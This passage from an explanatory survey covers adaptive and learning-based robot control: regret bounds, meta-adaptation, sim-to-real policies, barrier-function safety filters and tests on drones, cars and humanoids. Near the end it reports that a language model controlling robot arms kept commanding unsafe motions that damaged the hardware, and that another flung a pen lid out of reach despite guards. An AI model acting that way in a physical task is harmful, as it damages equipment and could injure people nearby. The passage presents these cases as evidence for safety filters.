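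They therefore bound the competitive ratio, the worst-case ratio of the algorithm's cost to the true optimum. The learner chooses a point y_t and incurs a "hitting cost" for missing a target v_t. It also incurs a switching cost of ½‖y_t − Σ C_i y_{t−i}‖², which depends on its last p choices. If y is a robot's position, the switching cost can penalize acceleration. The learner receives the shape of the hitting cost and a set of possible targets before choosing, and the actual target only afterwards.

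The algorithm, Optimistic Regularized Online Balanced Descent, begins each round by recomputing its previous choice as if it had known the previous target. It continues from this corrected history so old errors don't accumulate. Then it assumes the most favourable target in the set and minimises the hitting cost plus a multiple of the switching cost.

To apply this to a robot, Shi and colleagues translate the control problem into the same form. The resulting controller's cost is at most a constant times the optimal cost, regardless of the disturbances or the length of the run. The constant grows as past choices affect the present more strongly. They assume that the linear dynamics are known exactly, that disturbances enter through the control input, and that the next few cost weights are available in advance. In simulations of 200 steps with slowly varying disturbances, the controller beat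 the best linear controller even without advance information about each disturbance. The two performed about equally when disturbances were unpredictable.

The robot doesn't have to be stable without control, since the example has a > 1. A constant ratio also provides some stability. If the wind dies down for good, the optimal total cost stays finite, so the algorithm's total cost does too. As long as the cost continues to penalize the state, the state must then converge.

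### Learning from one wind to the next

Shi, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Adaptive Nonlinear Control*, return to unknown dynamics. Their robot meets N environments in turn, such as different winds, and spends T steps in each:

x_{t+1} = f₀(x_t) + B(x_t)u_t − f(x_t, c) + w_t

The functions f₀ and B are known, while f is unknown and depends on the environment c. As in Neural-Fly, the controller predicts f using a large set of shared parameters and a small set specific to the current wind, and cancels the predicted f. One online learning algorithm updates the small set after every step. Another updates the shared parameters each time an environment ends, so they keep improving during use, whereas Neural-Fly fixed them before the flight.

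The guarantee concerns the average distance of the state from its target. With gradient descent at both levels, and a loss that is convex in all the parameters together, this distance is at most

γ/(1 − ρ) · √(W² + c₁/√N + c₂/√T)

where W is the largest disturbance, γ measures how far a push moves the robot, ρ measures how slowly the effect fades, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The corresponding bound for a controller that knows f is γW/(1 − ρ), so the price of learning vanishes as N and T grow. A conventional adaptive controller, which updates all its parameters at every step, has a bound that doesn't improve with N. But the comparison favours Shi and colleagues' method only when N exceeds T. At 50 updates a second, a wind that lasts two seconds takes up 100 steps, so the robot would have to meet more than 100 winds.

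The neural-network version has no such bound, but in simulation it did best among the controllers that didn't know f. On a pendulum in changing wind, its average error was 0.093, against 0.147 for the convex version and 0.311 for the conventional baseline. A controller that knew f averaged 0.034. On a simulated drone, the convex version barely improved on the baseline (0.251 against 0.283). The convex version models the unknown force as a shared part plus a wind part, but the aerodynamic force depends on the product of wind speed, tilt and motor speed.

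This paper assumes that the known dynamics f₀ are exponentially input-to-state stable, meaning that the effect of any push fades at a fixed rate. In practice, another feedback controller has to provide this stability before the learning starts.

### What a small average can hide

An excursion that adds 100 to the total loss raises the average by only 0.01 per round over 10,000 rounds, but the drone may hit a wall during it. The scalar example has the same problem on a smaller scale. Starting from x = 0.1, its total squared error is about 4.00, and the error peaks at 2.00. A constant error of 0.02 over 10,000 time units would give the same total.

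A controller's regret can indicate whether it stabilises a linear system. Karapetyan, Tsiamis and colleagues (2022), in *Implications of Regret on Stability of Linear Dynamical Systems*, compare feedback of the form u = −Kx under bounded disturbances with the best sequence of inputs in hindsight. If the system and K don't change over time, the regret grows no faster than the number of rounds, T, if and only if the closed loop is asymptotically stable. For example, if errors in the loop neither grow nor fade, a constant push moves the state a little further each round, and the total squared error grows like T³. A stabilising controller's total grows only like T, so the regret also grows like T³. For systems and gains that vary over time, regret of order T still implies asymptotic stability under mild conditions, but the converse can fail.

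The cost must penalize every direction in which the state can grow. Discounting, which is standard in reinforcement learning, breaks this condition because it makes later costs count for less. If the state grows by 5 per cent a step, its square grows by about 10 per cent, and a discount factor of 0.9 keeps the total discounted cost finite. Karapetyan and colleagues show that an unstable controller can then pass the regret test. Their theorem also excludes gains that depend on the robot's history, so it does not cover adaptive controllers.

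It also requires that some policy can stabilise the system. Xu gives the example of a network that no policy can stabilise, because its inputs move a quantity between nodes but can't change the total. Disturbances may push the total up forever, but the increase is the same under every policy, so it cancels out of the comparison and the regret can still be low. Another option is to restrict the benchmark, as *Steady-state Based Approach to Online Non-stochastic Control* (2026) does by comparing the learner only with controllers that stabilise the system at a guaranteed rate. This makes the benchmark sensible but doesn't by itself keep the learner's state within limits.

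*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Li, 2026) is the most direct recent attempt to derive the stability of adaptive controllers from their regret. Li's controller refits a nonlinear model to all past data at every step and chooses the input for which the model predicts the desired output. Li shows that fitting past data isn't enough to guarantee stability, using a system whose dynamics have a narrow bump at an unknown place. The fitted model can always put the bump at the system's current state, because no past data contradict it. The controller then corrects for a bump that isn't there, and the output doubles at every step even though every model fits the past data perfectly.

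Confining the parameters to a bounded set, as projection does, rules this out because it limits the number of places to put the bump. Li also assumes that a suitable input always exists, that the inputs stay bounded when the outputs do, and that differences between the possible models grow at most in proportion to the signals. The last assumption allows the unknown term to grow with the state, as ax does. Under these assumptions, the total squared prediction error, which Li calls regret, grows more slowly than T. As a result, the average squared output and input stay bounded, and the average squared tracking error falls to the variance of the noise, the lowest level possible. The system also stays stable under small unmodelled dynamics, which partly answers Rohrs.

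Learning can be slow, however, when there are many parameters. With d parameters and well-behaved noise, the average squared prediction error shrinks roughly as T^(−2/(d+2)), and Li proves that this controller can't do better in general. That is fast for one parameter, but for the 5,000 weights that He and colleagues adapt in flight, the exponent is about −0.0004, so the bound hardly falls in any realistic run.

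Li's result also limits peaks only loosely, by showing that the largest squared output grows more slowly than T. Part of the reason is that Li allows noise of unlimited size, and no controller could keep the output within a fixed range under such noise. But a limit that may grow with the length of the flight can't rule out hitting a wall at a fixed distance.

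## Reinforcement learning and the enforcement of safety limits

In most reinforcement learning, a collision only reduces the policy's reward, so training makes collisions rarer but does not eliminate them. A safety filter can rule them out, but it needs some advance knowledge of the dynamics, which learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The policy gradient

Policy gradient methods use a partly random policy, which assigns a probability π_θ(u|x) to each control input u in state x, often as a bell curve around a preferred value. The parameters θ are usually the weights of a neural network. The algorithm runs the policy many times and records the states, inputs and rewards. It then gives each input a score A, called its advantage, which measures how much more reward followed that input than follows on average from the same state. It changes θ to make inputs with positive scores more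 likely and those with negative scores less likely, then repeats the process with the new policy.

If J(θ) is the expected total reward, the direction of the change is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σ A(x_t, u_t) ∇ log π_θ(u_t|x_t) ]

The logarithm turns the probability of a whole run, which is a long product of policy and dynamics probabilities, into a sum. The dynamics terms don't contain θ, so differentiating with respect to θ removes them. The algorithm therefore needs data from runs but doesn't need a model of the robot.

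Suppose that at x = 1 the policy draws u from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5. The gradient with respect to the mean is A(u + 1)/0.25. A draw of −1.5 that turns out well (A = 1) gives a gradient of −2, so a step size of 0.05 moves the mean to −1.1. A draw of −0.5 that turns out badly (A = −1) gives the same gradient and also moves the mean to −1.1.

This procedure has no counterpart to a Lyapunov function. In the earlier scalar system with a = 3 and the policy u = −θx, x grows by about 10 per cent in one time unit when θ = 2.9 and shrinks by about 10 per cent when θ = 3.1. A few short, noisy runs may not be enough to tell the two policies apart, but after 50 time units the first has multiplied x by 148.

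Convergence proofs exist for simple cases. Guha and Annaswamy (2021) note in *Online Policies for Real-Time Control Using MRAC-RL* that Q-learning finds the best policy if there are finitely many states and inputs, the dynamics stay fixed and the learner keeps trying every combination. Robots don't meet these conditions because their positions are continuous and their dynamics change. *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues, 2021) reports no analytical guarantees for general deep networks, except where researchers add correction terms to prove stability. Even the best policy may crash the robot now and then if speed earns enough reward.

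### From simulation to the robot

A policy fails constantly early in training, so engineers usually train it in simulation before running it on the robot, a method called sim-to-real transfer. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a policy for a 12-kilogram four-legged robot on a desktop computer in 24 hours, using 1.2 billion simulation steps, or about 139 days of walking.

A simulator never matches the real robot exactly. The common remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulated dynamics during training in the hope that the real robot's dynamics will fall within the range. Kumar and colleagues varied the friction coefficient from 0.05 to 4.5, the payload from 0 to 6 kilograms and the motor strength by 10 per cent either way. However, a single policy for all these conditions tends to be cautious in each of them.

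Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) lets the policy adjust to its conditions instead. During training, an encoder network compresses 17 numbers describing those conditions into eight, which the policy receives. The real robot has no sensors for the original 17, so a second network learns to estimate the eight from the last half-second of states and control inputs. This is possible because the same command moves a leg differently on ice and on concrete. Kumar and colleagues trained the second network on runs in which the policy used its imperfect estimates, so that the training data also included stumbles.

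The eight numbers serve the same purpose as â in an adaptive controller and, like â, don't have to be physically correct. RMA succeeded in 73.5 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 62.4 per cent for domain randomisation alone and 76.2 per cent for a policy given the true conditions. A version that estimated the physical quantities themselves succeeded in only 56.5 per cent.

RMA lacks the proof, however. An adaptive controller changes â by a rule that makes V decrease, so a bad estimate can't persist while it is causing errors. RMA's estimator stops learning when training ends. If the ground behaves unlike anything in the simulator, no rule moves the eight numbers towards values that work. The real robot crossed sand, mud and tall grass without a failure and went down the stairs on a hiking trail in 70 per cent of trials, though its training had included no stairs. Sudden drops and rocks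 that blocked several legs sometimes made it fall. The spring 2025 *Course Schedule* for Shi's 16-831 lists RMA alongside Neural-Fly.

### Adaptive control beneath a learned policy

Another approach keeps the adaptive controller and uses reinforcement learning to set the target it follows. Guha and Annaswamy train a policy on a simulated reference model, whose parameters are the designer's best guess at the real machine's. In operation, the policy controls the reference model, and an adaptive inner loop makes the real machine follow it.

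For the scalar system, let the reference model be dx_r/dt = a_r x_r + u_r, where the learned policy chooses u_r, and let e = x − x_r. The inner loop is then

u = u_r + a_r x_r − âx − ke, with dâ/dt = γxe

Replacing x with e in the earlier Lyapunov function gives dV/dt = −ke², so the real state converges to the reference state for any value of a.

The proof shows that the real drone follows the reference model, and it assumes that the policy already controls that model well. If the policy crashes the simulated drone, the real drone crashes too. The proof also assumes exact measurements of the whole state, known nonlinear functions with unknown coefficients, a known sign for the effect of the control input u, and no delay. Annaswamy and colleagues extend the approach to motors with limited force and prove, for one class of systems, that the regret stays constant. With persistent excitation,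 the parameter estimates also converge. Their performance evidence comes from simulations of drones landing on a moving platform.

*DATT* (Deep Adaptive Trajectory Tracking; Huang, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023), which Shi co-authored, uses adaptive control to supply one of the policy's inputs. It trains the policy in simulation, giving it the true disturbance force and the next 0.6 seconds of the desired path. On the real drone, an L1 adaptive estimator supplies the force. The estimator predicts the drone's velocity, attributes any difference from the measured velocity to a force, and smooths the result.

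The 40-gram drone had to follow ten zigzags whose corners no drone can fly exactly. A conventional L1 adaptive controller, whose stability theory covers smooth paths, crashed on all of them, even without wind. Huang and colleagues concede that gentler settings might have prevented the crashes but made it less accurate on other paths. With fans blowing and a cardboard plate hanging from the drone, DATT, a learned policy that uses a force estimate, had a mean error of 16.1 centimetres on the zigzags. Model predictive control with the same estimator had an error of 24.3 centimetres, and a version of the learned policy without the force estimate crashed.

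DATT also tests an RMA-style network in place of the L1 estimator. The network did slightly better in simulation, with an error of 5.5 centimetres against 6.2, but worse on the real drone in all four conditions with the plate attached. Results varied widely between runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A plausible explanation is that the real drone produced data unfamiliar to the network, whereas the L1 estimator keeps correcting its estimate against the measured velocity. L1 control has its own stability theory, but DATT gives no theorem for the loop that contains the neural policy.

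### Safe sets and barrier functions

Tracking a path well is different from never crossing a line. The safe set is the set of states that the robot must never leave, and a control barrier function h describes it with a single number, which is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. The robot stays inside if every control input satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some positive constant α. Far from the edge h is large, so the robot may approach quickly. At the edge h is zero and must not fall. This is less demanding than a Lyapunov function, which must never increase anywhere, and it leaves the policy free to do as it likes in the middle of the set.

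A safety filter enforces the condition. It leaves the policy's proposed input unchanged if that input satisfies the condition and otherwise substitutes the nearest input that does.

The scalar example now has the limit |x| ≤ 2, with h = 4 − x². The designer knows that a ≤ 4 but not that a = 3. When x reaches 2 on its way to the peak of 2.24, â = 1 and the adaptive controller commands u = −4, which would leave x growing at a rate of 3 · 2 − 4 = 2. At this limit, the filter must ensure that ax + u ≤ 0 for every a up to 4, which requires u ≤ −8. It replaces −4 with −8, and x falls at a rate of 2.

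The filter acts before x reaches the edge. With α = 4, it first intervenes at about x = 1.29, and x never exceeds 1.64. In this example, the adaptive controller's stability proof still holds, because the filter's corrections always push x towards zero and make V fall faster. This doesn't hold in general. If an obstacle lies between the robot and its target, the filter may push the robot away from the target, and the proof no longer applies.

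The guarantee holds only if the assumed bound is correct. If a were 5, the filter's −8 would leave x growing at a rate of 2 at the limit. The controller's estimate can't replace the bound, because a filter that used â = 1 would allow any u below −2, including the −4. If the motor can deliver at most 6 in either direction, the widest limit the filter can guarantee is |x| ≤ 1.5, because 4 · 1.5 = 6.

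### A filter on an adapting policy

*Safe Deep Policy Adaptation* (Xiao, He and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Shi's group, combines a filter with an RMA-style policy. The system learns a model of the dynamics in simulation, infers the hidden conditions from recent history and fine-tunes on a set of real data 0.1 per cent the size of the simulated set. The filter requires the predicted value of h at the next step to be at least (1 − η)h + ε, where η is between 0 and 1 and ε is a safety margin.

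By their theorem, the robot stays in the safe set forever if ε exceeds the combined errors of the learned model and the inferred conditions. This generalizes the assumption that a ≤ 4. The errors must stay within known bounds for every state, input and environment, and an input that satisfies the filter must always exist. Xiao and colleagues suggest estimating ε from the fine-tuning data but acknowledge that exact error bounds are hard to obtain.

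They tested the system on a one-tenth-scale car that had to drive round an obstacle, sometimes dragging a box or a chair that it had never dragged in training. The percentages of safe runs were:

| Controller | Car alone | With box | With chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with fine-tuning | 75 | 90 | 100 |
| Filter without fine-tuning | 34 | 70 | 45 |
| RMA with a collision penalty | 25 | 50 | 25 |

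The filter and the real data both help. But every entry in the top row would be 100 if the theorem's assumptions had held. The worst result came with nothing attached to the car, so unfamiliar loads can't fully explain the shortfall.

### Agile But Safe

In early 2024, legged robots that avoided obstacles typically moved at less than 1 metre per second. A four-legged robot from Shi's group reached a peak of 3.1 metres per second in *Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). An agile policy moves the robot towards the goal, and a recovery policy takes over when the agile one seems likely to fail.

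A learned reach-avoid value V decides when to switch. (This V is not a Lyapunov function.) In its exact form it satisfies

V(x) = max{ζ(x), min{l(x), V(x′)}}

where x′ is the next state under the agile policy, ζ is positive during a collision, and l is zero or negative at the goal. A collision now makes V positive. Arriving at the goal without one makes it zero or negative, and anywhere else V depends on what happens next. V is therefore at most zero exactly when the agile policy will reach the goal without a collision. A network learned to approximate V from 200,000 simulated runs. When its output rises above −0.05, the robot searches for a velocity that brings the value back down while still making progress, and the recovery policy tries to produce that velocity.

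In crowded simulated courses, the full system collided in 5.7 per cent of runs, against 21.7 per cent for the agile policy alone. It was only slightly slower in successful runs, averaging 2.08 metres per second against 2.39. The success rate was also similar, at 79.1 per cent against 77.3, because timeouts rose from 1.0 to 15.2 per cent of runs. Most of the avoided collisions therefore became runs in which the robot failed to arrive in time, which is a good trade if a collision could injure someone. On the real robot, the system succeeded in 9 or 10 of 10 runs in each of three places. Its one collision in a dim corridor happened because the vision network missed an object.

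An exact V would support a proof, but the network only approximates it. Its inputs are the robot's velocity, the relative position of the goal and eleven distances to obstacles, and it was trained on stationary obstacles. It also predicts what the agile policy will do, while the robot's safety during a recovery depends on the recovery policy. He and colleagues tried thresholds from −0.001 to −0.1, and the collision rate stayed between 4.3 and 5.8 per cent. If small errors in V were the only problem, a wider margin would have removed most of the collisions.

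### Humanoids

In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) moved the group's work to a humanoid, the 1.35-metre Unitree G1, and to motions such as kicks, one-legged balances and jumps of more than a metre. They first train policies in simulation to imitate people on video, then run them on the robot and record its motion. Replaying the recorded commands in the simulator gives a different motion, because the simulated physics is wrong. A second policy learns to adjust the commands until the simulated robot moves as the real one did. If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, for instance, it learns to weaken the leg commands. The researchers then add this correction to the simulator, retrain the original policy there and run it on the robot without the correction.

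This is adaptation between sessions, closer to fitting a better model than to an adaptive controller that adjusts while the robot is moving. On the real robot, it reduced the mean position error from 61 to 50 millimetres for a kick, and from 159 to 112 millimetres for a motion that hadn't contributed data. The real-robot comparison covers only these two motions and one baseline, the policy before retraining.

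During data collection, the motions overheated the joint motors, and two robots broke. Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recorded clips, so the team corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100 clips.

ASAP has no stability or safety theorem. Its limits on joint position, speed and torque are penalties in the reward, so the policy can exceed them if doing so raises its total reward. The group was still working on proofs in 2024, the date of its theorem for adapting every layer of a drone's network. But among the group's results described here, the formal guarantees cover only drones with a known basic model and a car with assumed error bounds, not humanoids.

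Barrier functions are used in humanoid research. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) cites SHIELD, a 2025 method for humanoids with learned dynamics, whose title describes its safety as "in expectation". Such a guarantee applies to averages or probabilities, so it is weaker than the one in the scalar example.

### Scale and testing instead of proofs

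Many roboticists would say that the way to get reliable robots is to train larger models on more varied data and test them heavily, rather than to work on proofs. The theorems assume known functions, bounded errors and instant motors, and real robots have none of these. A robot running RMA walked down stairs it had never trained on, while the controller with the stability theory crashed on every zigzag.

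The evidence for scale has become stronger. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave nine general-purpose multimodal language models direct control of a pair of robot arms for tasks such as stacking bowls and capping a pen. The title refers to Richard Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. The best average score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. The strongest models reached 45 to 48 per cent, which leaves room for only about one more doubling, but the rate of progress is striking for models that aren't specialised for robots.

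The same paper also contains a good argument for filters. In an earlier study that Leet and colleagues describe, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat all 40 published robot policies on a simulated benchmark. The researchers in that study stopped testing it on real arms after 33 trials because it kept commanding unsafe motions that damaged the hardware. Leet and colleagues passed every command through two guards, which clipped it to the arms' operating limits and restricted how far an arm could move at once.

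Establishing a low failure rate also takes many test runs. Ten successes in ten runs are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 26 per cent. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, all in conditions like those it will meet in use. Simulation makes that many runs practical, but the result applies only to the simulated robot.

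The two approaches conflict less than this debate suggests, because a filter works with any policy, even one far too large to analyse. The filter needs a bound such as a ≤ 4, and in practice much of the evidence for that bound has to come from testing. Someone also has to specify the safe set, which is harder. The guards in Leet and colleagues' experiments limited where the arms could go and how far they could move, but Anthropic's Opus 5.5 still squeezed a pen lid so that it shot out of reach.
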